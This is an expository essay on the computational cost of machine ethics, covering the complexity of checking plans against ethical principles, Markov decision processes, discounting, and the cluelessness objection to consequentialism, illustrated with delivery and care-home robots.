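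A designer working with rankings doesn't have to use a rule that is hard to compute. Choosing the option with the most first-place rankings takes one addition per resident, and here it also selects X. But this rule ignores the rest of each ranking, so it can choose an option that a majority ranks last.

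## From single acts to plans

A machine can apply even Kemeny's rule in a few dozen steps when it has three options to rank. The number of options grows quickly once the machine can combine acts, because each combination, and often each ordering of the same acts, is a separate option.

### Counting plans with an oracle

Stenseke isolates this growth by giving the machine an oracle that returns the value of any option's outcome in one step. The machine then doesn't have to predict outcomes or add up welfare, so the only work left to count is its queries to the oracle. He works through several problems in which the machine must find the best option and may perform each act at most once.

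If the machine may perform only one of *n* acts, it evaluates the consequences of each and picks the best. If it may perform one or two, there are *n*(*n* + 1)/2 possible sets to evaluate. There are *n*² options if the two orders of each pair are counted separately, as they should be when order can matter. For example, a delivery robot that charges its battery before driving to Ana arrives late, but if it drives first, it may run out of power halfway.

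If the machine may perform one or more of *n* acts, it has 2ⁿ − 1 sets of acts to consider. If order also matters, four acts give 64 plans: 4 single acts, 12 ordered pairs, 24 ordered triples and 24 orders of all four. In general, *n* acts give *e* · *n*! − 1 ordered plans, rounded down, where *e* is about 2.718.

| What the machine may choose | Number of options | 4 acts | 10 acts | 20 acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
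| One act | *n* | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| One or two acts, in any order | *n*(*n* + 1)/2 | 10 | 55 | 210 |
| One or two acts, in a set order | *n*² | 16 | 100 | 400 |
| Any set of acts | 2ⁿ − 1 | 15 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| Any ordered selection | *e* · *n*! − 1, rounded down | 64 | 9,864,100 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

At a billion questions per second, the last entry would take about 210 years. Doing nothing adds one option to each row.

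If the values follow no pattern, a machine must query the value of every set to be sure of finding the best one. Ten acts can form 1,023 sets. After 1,022 queries, the remaining set could still be better than all the others, because its value can't be inferred from theirs. This limit holds whether or not P and NP differ, since even unlimited computing time between queries would not reveal the missing value.

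A machine that doesn't need the best plan can evaluate far fewer plans. If it draws 299 at random, it has a 95% chance of drawing at least one from the best 1%, however many plans there are. But the best 1% may include very bad plans. If only one order of acts gets a patient to hospital in time, almost all the plans in the best 1% fail.

Most real acts follow a pattern. Suppose the robot has 20 errands, and the time each one takes depends only on where the previous errand left the robot. For each set of completed errands and each possible last errand, the robot can store the fastest order and discard the rest. This takes about *n*² · 2ⁿ steps for *n* errands, or 420 million for 20. The growth is still exponential, but the machine needs less than a second instead of 210 years.

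Stenseke's counts also depend on the rule that no act occurs twice. If the robot can repeat its acts, ten acts yield 10²⁰ plans of exactly 20 steps, and plans can be any length. A machine can't go through an infinite list of plans, so it needs a description of what the acts do.

### Plans as routes through states

The planning formalism that Lindner and colleagues used for the trolley problem provides such a description. Each act has a precondition, such as "the gate is unlocked", and a list of effects, some of which may depend on further conditions. Other events happen by themselves at fixed times. The designer specifies the initial state, the agent's goal and a value for each fact. The designer can also give each act a value that doesn't depend on its effects.

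The value of a plan is the value of its final state. If Ben's wait matters even though it has ended by then, the designer has to add a variable that becomes true when he waits and stays true. Lindner and colleagues judge whole plans because a good plan can include steps that make things worse for a while. A test that required every step to improve the state would forbid a plan in which the robot has to block the pavement briefly to unload a ramp.

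A machine can limit its search even if acts may repeat. Leaving aside timed events, a shortest plan never passes through the same state twice, so with *n* yes-or-no variables it has at most 2ⁿ − 1 acts. Some shortest plans are this long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

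In such cases, the plan is too long to serve as a short proof that the goal is reachable, so the question of whether a goal is reachable is probably not in NP. It is in PSPACE, because a machine that follows a plan needs to store only the current state. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* uses this reasoning for a related planning language. The machine also has to find the plan, but by a standard theorem, searching systematically takes only polynomially more memory than always guessing correctly. The question is also at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE, which makes it PSPACE-complete.

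### Six tests for a finished plan

Lindner and colleagues ask how hard it is to check a plan that another program has produced. They formalize six ethical principles and apply them to two cases. The first is the lever version of the trolley problem. In the second, the agent can save the five people only by pushing a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. The designer assigns pushing a value of −1 and pulling the lever a value of 0.

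| Principle | A plan passes if | Pulling the lever | Pushing the man | Checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | none of its acts is bad in itself | passes | fails | polynomial |
| Do no harm | skipping some of its acts could not have removed any final harm | fails | fails | co-NP-complete |
| No instrumental harm | no final harm was a means to the goal | passes | fails | co-NP-complete |
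| Double effect | it has no bad acts, no bad aims, at least one good aim, no harm as a means, and a final value above 0 | passes | fails | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | no reachable state has a higher value | passes | passes | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | no other plan could have avoided any final harm | fails | fails | PSPACE-complete |

The Asimovian principle takes its name from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or to allow harm through inaction. In these two cases no plan satisfies the principle, because a different choice could have saved whoever dies.

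The deontological test takes one step per act, since the machine only has to look up the value the designer gave that act. For double effect, the machine can quickly check every condition except the one that forbids using harm as a means. That condition is the same as the principle against instrumental harm, so double effect and that principle have the same complexity.

### Why the harm tests try every selection of acts

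To apply the do-no-harm principle, the machine simulates the plan with some acts left out. If leaving them out makes a later act impossible, the simulation skips that act too.

Leaving out one act at a time isn't enough, for the same reason that the but-for test fails when an effect has a backup cause. If the robot puts one cart at the top of Ben's ramp and another at the bottom, only leaving out both acts removes the harm.

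It is also not enough to test skipping each act alone and then the whole plan. Suppose the ramp has two gates, each with a button that opens the gate when it is shut and shuts it when it is open. Both gates start shut, and the robot presses each button twice, which leaves them shut. Ben could get through only if the robot skipped exactly one press at each gate. Skipping a single press would open only one gate, and skipping all four would open neither, so both tests would find that Ben is still blocked. The acts that must be skipped to change the outcome could be any selection from the plan, so for a plan with n acts the machine may have to simulate all 2ⁿ − 1 selections. That is 1,023 simulations for 10 acts and about a billion for 30.

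The test for instrumental harm works similarly, but the machine removes effects instead of acts. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent switches on an electric light and lights a candle to make an object visible. The object stays visible if the machine removes the illumination from only one source, so the machine has to remove both to discover that the illumination was a means to the goal.

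Unless P and NP are the same, no method avoids the search in general. Suppose Ben is stuck behind a shut gate. The robot's plan turns on *n* switches, then runs a controller that opens the gate if the switches meet some complicated condition, and finally shuts the gate. For Ben to have got out, the robot would have had to skip the last act, and the switches would have had to meet the condition. As with the relays and the lamp, the robot can produce any combination by choosing which switches to leave off, so finding out whether the plan fails the test is NP-complete. Lindner and colleagues prove their theorem with this type of construction. It shows that failing the test is NP-hard and therefore that passing is co-NP-hard, which is what the theorem needs, although they describe it as showing that failing is co-NP-hard.

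Limiting the search to small sets of acts again saves computation but can miss ways to avoid a harm. If the machine skips at most three acts at a time, checking a 30-act plan takes 4,525 simulations, but a harm that disappears only when four acts are skipped together will look unavoidable.

### Why the utilitarian test is harder

The do-no-harm test involves only parts of the plan being examined, whereas the utilitarian test involves every state that any plan could reach. To show that a plan fails the utilitarian test, a machine can pick a state with a higher value and follow a route to it, storing only the current state, so the problem is in PSPACE.

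Lindner and colleagues show that it is also PSPACE-hard by turning any planning problem into a utilitarian one. Suppose someone wants to know whether a robot can get a wheelchair out of a crowded warehouse by moving crates in the right order. We add a lamp, which the robot can switch on at any time, and a bell, which it can ring only once the wheelchair is out. A lit lamp and a rung bell are each worth 1, and everything else is worth 0.

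The plan "switch on the lamp" leads to a final state worth 1. If the robot can get the wheelchair out, it can also ring the bell and reach a state worth 2, so the plan fails the utilitarian test. If it can't, no reachable state is worth more than 1, and the plan passes. With a fast utilitarian test, we could therefore quickly decide whether a given planning problem has a solution.

The difficulty in this proof comes from working out which states the agent can reach. Evaluating a state is easy, because the welfare function just adds two numbers. The Asimovian test has the same difficulty. If we count it as a harm that the wheelchair is still inside, doing nothing fails the test exactly when some plan gets the wheelchair out.

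Valuing one plan takes little computation. Simulating 20 acts with five effects each takes about 100 updates, and adding up the values of 300 facts takes 299 additions. The machine can find the best of ten such plans in about 4,000 steps, but this doesn't rule out a better plan outside the list.

Other welfare functions show the same contrast. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) ranks plans by a list of values in order of priority, without adding anything up. Grandi, Lorini and Parker report in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* that comparing two plans in this framework takes polynomial time, while testing whether any plan is better than a given one is PSPACE-complete. A comparison of two plans is also easy to explain, according to *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, because one value or set of values always decides it.

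The PSPACE result therefore applies to maximizing rather than to consequentialism in general. A satisficer can check a plan it already has with one simulation, and a progressive consequentialist can do so with two. A satisficer without a plan still has to do the whole search in the worst case. With a threshold of 2, for example, it would have to find out whether the robot can get the wheelchair out.

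The maximizer's task also becomes easier if only short plans count as options. A better plan with at most 50 acts is a short proof that the original plan isn't the best, so the utilitarian test is then in co-NP, like the tests for harm. The test is also in co-NP if acts never undo one another's effects, because each fact then has to become true only once and no useful plan is longer than the list of facts. If all these facts are also harmless, the machine can carry out every act whose precondition holds until no new facts become true. The final state is the best one it can reach, and finding it takes polynomial time.

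### How Reynolds reached a different ranking

Reynolds analysed the time needed to meet a "satisfaction condition" for each theory and put consequentialism and deontology in equivalent complexity classes. His abstract gives the ranking but not the conditions. Stenseke and Balkenius report in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* that he found both theories require exponential time in the worst case. They say this conflicts with the results of Lindner and colleagues, who found that a machine can check deontological permissibility in linear time.

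There is no conflict for consequentialism, because a machine can solve every problem in PSPACE in exponential time, and nobody knows a method that always solves the PSPACE-complete ones much faster.

The results for deontology do differ, probably because the two analyses formalize different tasks. Lindner and colleagues assume that the designer has already judged each act, so the machine only has to read the labels. A rule such as "never leave a wheelchair user without a way out" provides no labels, so the machine has to predict where Ben will be and which ramps will be open. If a rule forbids certain combinations of acts, such as leaving both carts on the ramp, the designer may need a label for every set of acts, or 1,023 labels for ten acts. Lindner and colleagues' result for double effect shows that a principle can include the deontological test and still require an exponential search.

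An experiment by Stenseke and Balkenius shows how following a rule can take little computation if a machine has already worked out the best act. Their simulated agents repeatedly faced ten situations, each with several possible acts whose values ranged from −40 to 40. One agent tried every act, then compared all the recorded values each time a situation recurred. Another tried and compared the acts only once, stored the best act for each situation as a rule, and followed that rule from then on. It reached the same values with a twentieth of the computation. This approach works only if situations recur and no trial does lasting damage.

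### Policies for an uncertain world

A plan in this sense is a fixed sequence of acts, which is enough when the agent knows the initial state and the effects of every act. When chance plays a part, the agent may do better by observing what happens before choosing its next act. In the delivery example, the pavement has an expected value of 8 and the park has a value of 7. Suppose the robot can first drive to a corner from which it can see the pavement, and that doing so doesn't lower the value of either route. If Ben is there, it takes the park, which is worth 7. If not, it takes the pavement, which is then worth 10. The expected value is 8.5, which is better than committing to either route in advance.

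A rule that assigns an act to each situation the agent may find itself in is called a policy. The standard model for choosing one is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of acts, and the probability of each next state given the current state and the act. If only the final state matters, the machine can work backwards from the horizon. Let Vₜ(s) be the highest expected value it can achieve from state *s* at time *t*. At the horizon, this is the welfare function. At every earlier step,

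Vₜ(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₜ₊₁(s′)

With 1,000 states, five acts and 50 steps, this takes about 50 × 5 × 1,000² = 250 million multiplications, although there are about 9 × 10³⁴ sequences of 50 acts. The machine doesn't have to examine every sequence, because the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent reached it. The problem is in P if the input lists every state.

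If the input describes states by variables, a list of the states is exponentially longer than the description. Suppose each act has two possible results. With 20 yes-or-no variables, the same calculation takes about half a billion multiplications. With 60, it would take about 18,000 years at a billion multiplications per second. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that, when the number of steps has no limit, the problem in this form is complete for EXPTIME, the class of yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve in exponential time. EXPTIME provably contains problems outside P, so this problem has no polynomial-time method, and that conclusion doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. If the number of steps is no larger than the length of the description, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

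Both results concern finding the best policy. To evaluate a policy it already has, the machine can run rollouts as before. About 53,000 rollouts per policy are enough to estimate the values of 1,000 policies, all to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 with 95% confidence, compared with 18,445 for a single policy.

### When the agent can't see the whole state

Suppose the robot can't see the pavement from the corner and has to rely on a sensor. The sensor detects Ben with probability 0.9 if he is there and gives a false alarm with probability 0.1 if he isn't. After an alarm, the chance that Ben is there rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The pavement is then worth 10 − 0.9 × 4 = 6.4, so the robot takes the park. Without an alarm, the chance falls to 0.1, and the pavement is worth 9.6. The two results are equally likely, so the policy has an expected value of 8.3. The sensor adds 0.3 to the expected value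 of the robot's choice, compared with 0.5 for a clear view.

The robot might also stop to take a second reading, which would delay the lunch. To decide, it has to consider what it would do after each possible reading, including any later ones. This kind of decision problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. With two possible readings per step, a policy for five steps specifies 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices. If each choice is between two acts, there are 2³¹, or about two billion, policies. For ten steps there are 1,023 choices and about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ policies.

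Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if the input lists every state. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that, without a limit on steps, it is undecidable whether some policy has an expected value above a given threshold. This means that no procedure can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

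The undecidability depends on requiring an exact answer. If later steps count for less and less, the machine can ignore everything beyond some step and still come within any fixed margin of the best value. The difficulty also arises outside ethics. A robot designed only to deliver lunches on time still has to determine whether another sensor reading is worth the delay.

### Several agents

Suppose two delivery robots share one welfare function, but each sees only its own street and they can't communicate. Daniel Bernstein, Shlomo Zilberstein and Neil Immerman proved in 2000 that finding their best joint policy for a limited number of steps is complete for NEXPTIME, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a machine can check a proposed proof of "yes" in exponential time. NEXPTIME includes all of EXPTIME, so no polynomial-time method exists, and the best methods may well need more than exponential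 time.

The problem is harder than for a single robot because neither robot has access to the other's readings. A single robot can summarize its past readings as a probability for each state and plan from there. With two robots, each must also consider what readings the other may have received and how it will act on them. If they could share every reading instantly and freely, they could plan as a single robot, and the problem would be PSPACE-complete again.

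Even a short list can be hard to evaluate when agents don't know one another's plans. Grandi and colleagues describe a childcare robot, Rob, and two children, Adam and Beth. The most important value is that each child has a toy, the next is that nobody takes a toy from anyone else, and the last is that both children have the same number of toys. If Rob controls everything and there is only one toy, the best plan is to give it to one child. If equality came first instead, Rob should keep the toy.

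When the children act for themselves, each of Rob's plans can have many results. With four toys there are 24 possible moves, each transferring one toy from one person to another. Everyone can also do nothing, so each child has 25 options at every step. Over four steps, Adam and Beth together can act in 25⁸ ways, or about 150 billion. Grandi and colleagues consider two ways to compare Rob's plans, by their best possible results or by their worst. Either way, deciding which of two plans is better is PSPACE-complete.

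The extra computation may not settle the choice. If Rob holds all the toys at the start, all his plans have equally bad worst cases, because Adam can block every transfer Rob attempts while Beth violates as many values as possible. Comparing best cases fails in another example, where several agents want someone to empty a bin. Doing nothing has the same best case as emptying the bin, since somebody else might empty it. Grandi and colleagues suggest also considering whether the agent would be to blame for a violated value, for example because it could have prevented the violation given what the others did. This distinguishes doing nothing from emptying the bin, but deciding whether an agent would be blameworthy is also PSPACE-complete.

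A machine that maximizes expected value compares averages instead of extremes. If it has probabilities for what Adam and Beth will do, it can use them to sample the children's acts in each rollout. Comparing two of Rob's plans then takes about 21,900 rollouts per plan for the same precision and confidence as before, however many ways the children could act. But the estimates depend on how accurate the probabilities are, and the children may change what they do once they notice how Rob behaves.

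## How far ahead to look and how many beings to count

The comparison of Rob's plans ended after four steps, but Adam and Beth go on living after that. The delivery example ended at Ana's door. In both cases the designer picked the horizon. Classic consequentialism sets no such limit, because it counts all the consequences of an act, for all time.

### Effects that keep spreading

A short horizon might be enough if, as G. E. Moore thought, the effects of an act eventually shrink to trifling changes spread over a wide area. He thought such changes were unlikely to outweigh an obvious difference in the immediate effects. J. J. C. Smart compared the shrinking effects to ripples on a pond. If each step in a chain of effects were half the size of the one before, everything after the tenth step would add up to less than a thousandth of the total.

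Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that effects do not shrink like this. Suppose someone stops to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them reach every place at a different time, and they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilizes the egg. A different child is then born, and everything that child does is an effect of the help. Greaves expects the number of people whose identity depends on the act to grow with each generation.

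A designer who cuts the calculation short has to assume something about the consequences after that point. With a fixed horizon, the machine treats all options as equally good from then on. It can instead estimate how good the future will be from the last state it reaches, as chess programs do, but this assumes that the state contains enough information to predict what follows. A third method is to give later welfare less weight.

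### Discounting

Let uₜ be the welfare in the world at step *t*, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of an option is then

u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + …

If welfare at each step lies between −1 and 1, leaving out everything after the first H steps changes this total by at most

γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + γᴴ⁺² + … = γᴴ / (1 − γ)

To keep the error within ε, the machine therefore needs

H ≥ ln(1 / (ε(1 − γ))) / ln(1/γ)

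With γ = 0.99 and an allowed error of 1, the condition is 0.99ᴴ ≤ 0.01, which takes 459 steps.

| Discount factor | Largest possible total | Steps for an error of at most 1 | Steps for an error of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6,905 | 9,206 |

Making the error ten times smaller adds a fixed number of steps, but moving the discount factor γ closer to 1 adds many more, and with γ = 1 no finite horizon is enough. If the estimated totals for two options can each be off by up to 1, their ranking is uncertain unless the estimates differ by more than 2.

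The bound also depends on the limit on welfare per step. If total welfare can grow by 2% per step, for example because the population grows, a discount factor of 0.99 no longer makes the later steps negligible, since 1.02 × 0.99 is greater than 1. The horizon depends on the length of a step too. A factor of 0.99 per year gives a horizon of 459 years, while the same factor per second gives less than eight minutes.

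The moral objection to discounting is that the date of an experience doesn't affect how good or bad it is. If an experience's weight is multiplied by 0.99 for each year of delay, one person's pain today counts for slightly more than the same pain suffered by 100 people in 459 years. Sidgwick held that the time at which someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness, and in 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey called discounting for time alone ethically indefensible.

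Uncertainty about survival can justify the same formula without this assumption. If there is a 1% chance each year that humanity dies out, multiplying welfare in year *t* by 0.99ᵗ gives its expected value. The factor is then a factual estimate, so the designer can't choose it for convenience. A 1% annual risk implies only a 37% chance of surviving a century, whereas a 0.1% risk implies about 90%, so a designer who believes the risk is 0.1% needs to look further ahead.

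### Chaotic systems

Looking further ahead helps only if the machine can predict what it will find there. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small differences at the start grow exponentially. If an initial error δ₀ grows by a factor of e^λ per step, it reaches the largest acceptable error Δ after

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀)

steps. The predictable period thus grows only with the logarithm of the precision of the measurements. Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every day and the forecast is useful until the error reaches one degree. Measurements accurate to a thousandth of a degree allow a forecast of about ten days. If they were a million times as accurate, the forecast would cover about thirty.

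More computation can't make up for an imprecise starting measurement. Suppose you take a number between 0 and 1, double it at every step and drop any whole part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. In binary notation, each step deletes the first digit after the point and shifts the rest one place to the left. If only the first 30 binary digits of the starting number are known, none of them are left after 30 steps. A forecast of 1,000 steps takes almost no computation, but the starting number must be measured to about 300 decimal places.

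### Lenman's argument

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman based an argument against consequentialism on this kind of ignorance. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) reconstruct his argument. An identity-affecting act is one that changes who will exist.

1. Identity-affecting acts, and acts that lead to them, usually have massive effects that nobody can trace.
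2. Many of the most important acts are identity-affecting, and a great many trivial acts lead to ones that are.
3. So the foreseeable consequences of all these acts are a tiny part of their actual consequences.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever tell whether such an act is right.

The remaining steps apply this to Hitler. Starting the Holocaust changed who exists today, so if consequentialism is true, we can hardly tell whether he acted wrongly. But we can tell, so consequentialism is false.

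One way to resist the argument is to count fewer effects as consequences. If other people's voluntary acts break the causal chain, as in the case of the steak knives, most distant effects no longer count. MIT OpenCourseWare warns that this may stray too far from the spirit of consequentialism, because the reasons for relieving a famine don't seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it.

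Most consequentialists would reject the fourth premise and judge acts by expected value. Lenman objects that the only reason to choose by expected value would be that doing so actually has the best results, which again we can't know. A consequentialist can answer that expected value is the criterion of rightness, not a means to good results. On this view, Hitler's act was wrong because of what anyone could expect from it.

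Others accept that we are ignorant and deny that this refutes the theory. An Effective Altruism Forum essay with the same title as Lenman's, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, holds that the question of what fundamentally matters comes before whether we can reliably track it. Slater, in *The Journal of Ethics* in 2026, also considers accepting widespread ignorance. This is a possible position about what makes acts right, but it doesn't give the designer of a machine anything to compute.

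Slater's other reply appeals to "closed scenarios", which are described so that massive ramifications are impossible. A planning model, such as the one of the trolley problem, is a closed scenario, so a machine can work out which option in it has the best consequences. That verdict holds for a real railway only if later effects don't reverse it. Slater doesn't expect either reply to satisfy many people.

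### When unforeseeable effects cancel

The reply from expected value requires that the unforeseeable effects do not reverse the ranking. Greaves points out that these effects don't actually cancel out, although the requirement would be met if they did. Suppose that helping the old lady is worth 1 and also has 10,000 independent unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Their sum typically differs from zero by about 80, and this difference grows with the square root of the number of effects. Helping therefore turns out better than walking on in only 50.4% of cases.

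The expected value of the same 10,000 effects is zero, so helping is still better by 1 in expectation. Greaves argues that real unforeseeable effects are symmetrical in this way. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that walking on would.

The doubling rule shows how both claims can be true. Suppose the machine can place the starting number only within a certain interval, and an act shifts that number by half the interval's width. Thirty steps later, the act has moved the result by half the range from 0 to 1. But if every start in the interval is equally likely, every result is equally likely too, with or without the act, so the act doesn't change the forecast.

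Lenman objects that this reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. If we know only that someone will draw a book from a shelf, it gives the book a 1/2 chance of being red if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a smaller chance if we list ten colours. Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle needs restrictions. Medical researchers make similar assumptions when they start from a "flat" prior, and equal probabilities are clearly reasonable for two stories that differ only in which act comes first. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) accepts that no independent defence of the principle is possible, but argues that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality altogether.

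If the symmetry holds, the machine can skip simulating the symmetrical effects, because it needs only the difference between the two options and these effects don't change it. Simulating all 10,000 effects would take about 38,000 pairs of rollouts to reduce the sampling error to 1, and the result would be a less precise estimate of a figure the machine already had.

### When the evidence conflicts

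Greaves calls these cases "simple" cluelessness and contrasts them with "complex" cluelessness. In a complex case, we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also affects the size of the population, both directly and through later birth rates. These effects could be good or bad, and they could outweigh the direct benefit. The arguments that the world is overpopulated and the arguments that it is underpopulated are not symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out.

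One way to represent this is to give the machine a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the direct benefit of a donation is worth 10, and the effect through population is worth +30 with probability *p* and −30 otherwise. The expected value is 60*p* − 20. If any *p* from 0.2 to 0.8 fits the evidence, the expected value ranges from −8 to 28, while not donating is worth 0. Greaves considers several rules for such cases. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative is better for every probability in the set, so it permits both donating and not donating. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative is better for any probability in the set, so here it permits neither.

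The machine can calculate at once that donating is better if *p* is above 1/3. More computation would also help if the machine knew how strongly each factor influences the others and only had to calculate their combined effect. But computation can't supply those strengths, which have to come from evidence about birth rates, farming and so on. Even with a perfect population forecast, the machine would need a welfare function to determine whether a larger population is better, and total, average and critical-level functions can give different answers.

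Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, relates Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness to how much a causal link depends on other conditions. A light switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather, so this link is insensitive. Helping the old lady leads to a particular child's birth only because countless other things also happen, so that link is sensitive. Friederich holds that simple cluelessness usually involves sensitive links and can be ignored, whereas complex cluelessness usually involves several insensitive links, some of which count for the act and others against it.

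This means that some worries can be researched, since insensitive effects recur. The evaluator GiveWell examined whether distributing bednets makes mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, distorts local markets for nets, leads to unequal treatment or draws skilled workers away from more urgent tasks. It concluded that none of these effects is likely to outweigh the benefits. On population, Friederich points to decades in which life expectancy rose and the predicted ecological collapse did not happen. *Clues for Consequentialists* defends a related statistical reply, that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences even if nobody can trace the consequences of a single act. Such records help a machine choose a policy, but they cover only decades, while Greaves's question covers effects until the end of time.

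Friederich also gives an exception to his account. Alice has to catch a boat and comes to a fork with no signpost. Which road she takes reliably determines whether she catches it, but her cluelessness is simple because her evidence is the same for both roads. The symmetry of the evidence is therefore what makes it safe to ignore an unknown effect, and sensitive links matter because they usually produce that symmetry.

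Exact symmetry is rare, however. Friederich notes that helping the old lady makes the helper more likely to be friends with her five years later. He therefore counts a case as simple if there is no reason to expect either act to have substantially better unforeseeable consequences than the other. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) goes further and argues that Greaves's distinction fails, which would make cluelessness a bigger problem than she believes.

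In a 2020 lecture, Greaves suggested responding to complex cluelessness by choosing acts mainly for their expected effects on the far future, such as reducing the risk of human extinction. Friederich replies that these acts raise the same problem. For example, research on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth could limit global warming, but it could also weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions, and reflecting the sunlight would change rainfall. Unlike a charity, a technology that nobody has used has no past record for researchers to study, and even small trials might weaken governments' resolve.

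### Bounded Morality

A longer horizon also takes computation that the machine could use to distinguish more individuals. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, model this choice. They start from an interaction graph, a diagram with a node for each morally relevant entity and an edge wherever one entity's state can directly influence another's. An entity's next state depends on its own present state, the states of those that influence it, and the agent's act. Welfare at one time is a sum over nodes and edges:

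U(s) = Σ ψᵥ(sᵥ) + Σ ψᵤᵥ(sᵤ, sᵥ)

The first sum covers how each entity *v* fares, and the second covers morally relevant features of connected pairs, such as inequality between neighbours. The "ground-truth moral value" of a sequence of acts is the discounted sum of U over all future steps. Kanwal and colleagues assume a discount factor below 1 without defending it.

A machine with limited resources simplifies in two ways. It sorts the entities into groups, with an edge between two groups if any of their members interact, and it has to treat everyone in a group alike at every step. The number of groups plus the number of edges is the breadth, *b*. The machine also stops after a number of steps, the depth H. Simulating one course of action takes time proportional to *b* × H, and the machine must multiply this by the number of courses of action it examines. To study the trade-off, Kanwal and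 colleagues use a simpler cost function without this search factor:

cost = α*b* + β*b*Hᵖ

Here α is the computation needed to represent one group or edge, β is the computation needed to simulate it, and *p* is at least 1. With a fixed amount of computation, the greatest possible depth is roughly proportional to 1/*b*^(1/*p*), where *b* is the breadth. Doubling the breadth reduces the depth by about half if *p* is 1 and by about 30% if *p* is 2.

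Moral regret is the true value of the best possible course of action minus the true value of the one the machine chooses. Kanwal and colleagues define moral progress as lower expected regret on the same budget. They also count progress that comes from a larger budget, for example through better technology.

### Four patients on one budget

Suppose a robot in a care home decides which of four residents should get a new painkiller. The residents don't influence one another, so the breadth is the number of groups. Let α, β and *p* all be 1, and let the budget be 12. The robot can either distinguish all four residents and look 2 steps ahead (4 + 4 × 2 = 12) or distinguish two groups and look 5 steps ahead (2 + 2 × 5 = 12).

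The painkiller gives each resident an immediate benefit worth 6. On each of the two floors, one of the two residents has a weak heart, and the drug causes that person harm worth −14. The best choice is to treat only the two residents with healthy hearts, which is worth 12. The table gives the regret for two versions of the case, without discounting because there are so few steps.

| What the robot represents | Harm occurs at once | Harm occurs at step 4 |
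|---|---|---|
| Four individuals, 2 steps | 0 | 16 |
| Two floors, 5 steps | 12 | 12 |
| Healthy and weak hearts, 5 steps | 0 | 0 |

If the robot distinguishes individuals but looks only 2 steps ahead, it misses the delayed harm and treats everyone, for a result of 24 − 28 = −4. If it groups residents by floor, it foresees the harm in both versions, but treating a whole floor is worth 12 − 14 = −2, so it treats nobody. Looking further ahead is a better use of computation than distinguishing individuals if the probability that the harm is delayed exceeds 3/4. Grouping by heart condition takes as much computation as grouping by floor and eliminates the regret.

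To choose that grouping, the robot must already know that hearts matter and whose are weak. In Kanwal and colleagues' model, an "allocation rule" takes the state of the world as input and returns the groups and the depth. The budget does not include the computation needed to apply this rule, so the model leaves open how long the machine should take to choose what to think about.

Their example is an online network of two extremists, two moderates and one "connector" linking them. Sanctioning someone immediately makes them less polarized but causes resentment, which spreads and fades slowly. The options are to sanction nobody, only the extremists, or the extremists and the connector.

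| Horizon | Nobody | Extremists | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

With the short horizon, the machine sanctions the connector as well as the extremists, because its prediction includes the drop in polarization reaching the moderates but ends before the backlash through all the connector's links. Its regret is about 0.32. A machine with a long horizon has the same regret if it groups the connector with the extremists, because it then can't sanction the extremists alone. Three groups, one for each role, are enough to avoid this. The values in the first row are sums over two steps, although the formal definition would include a third. With the third step, they are −0.372 for sanctioning only the extremists and −0.177 for sanctioning the connector too, so the machine with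 the short horizon makes the same choice.

### What the model leaves out of the price

The simplified cost function can greatly understate how much computation planning takes. With a budget of a billion computational steps and all constants set to 1, it allows a breadth of 1,000 and a depth of almost a million. But if the machine decides separately for each of *b* individuals at each of H time steps whether to treat them, there are 2^(*b*H) courses of action. If the individuals interact so much that the machine has to simulate every course of action, a billion computational steps cover only five individuals over five time steps, even without counting the edges between individuals. Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge that planning may require exponentially many comparisons, and that local interactions can keep the number polynomial in the horizon.

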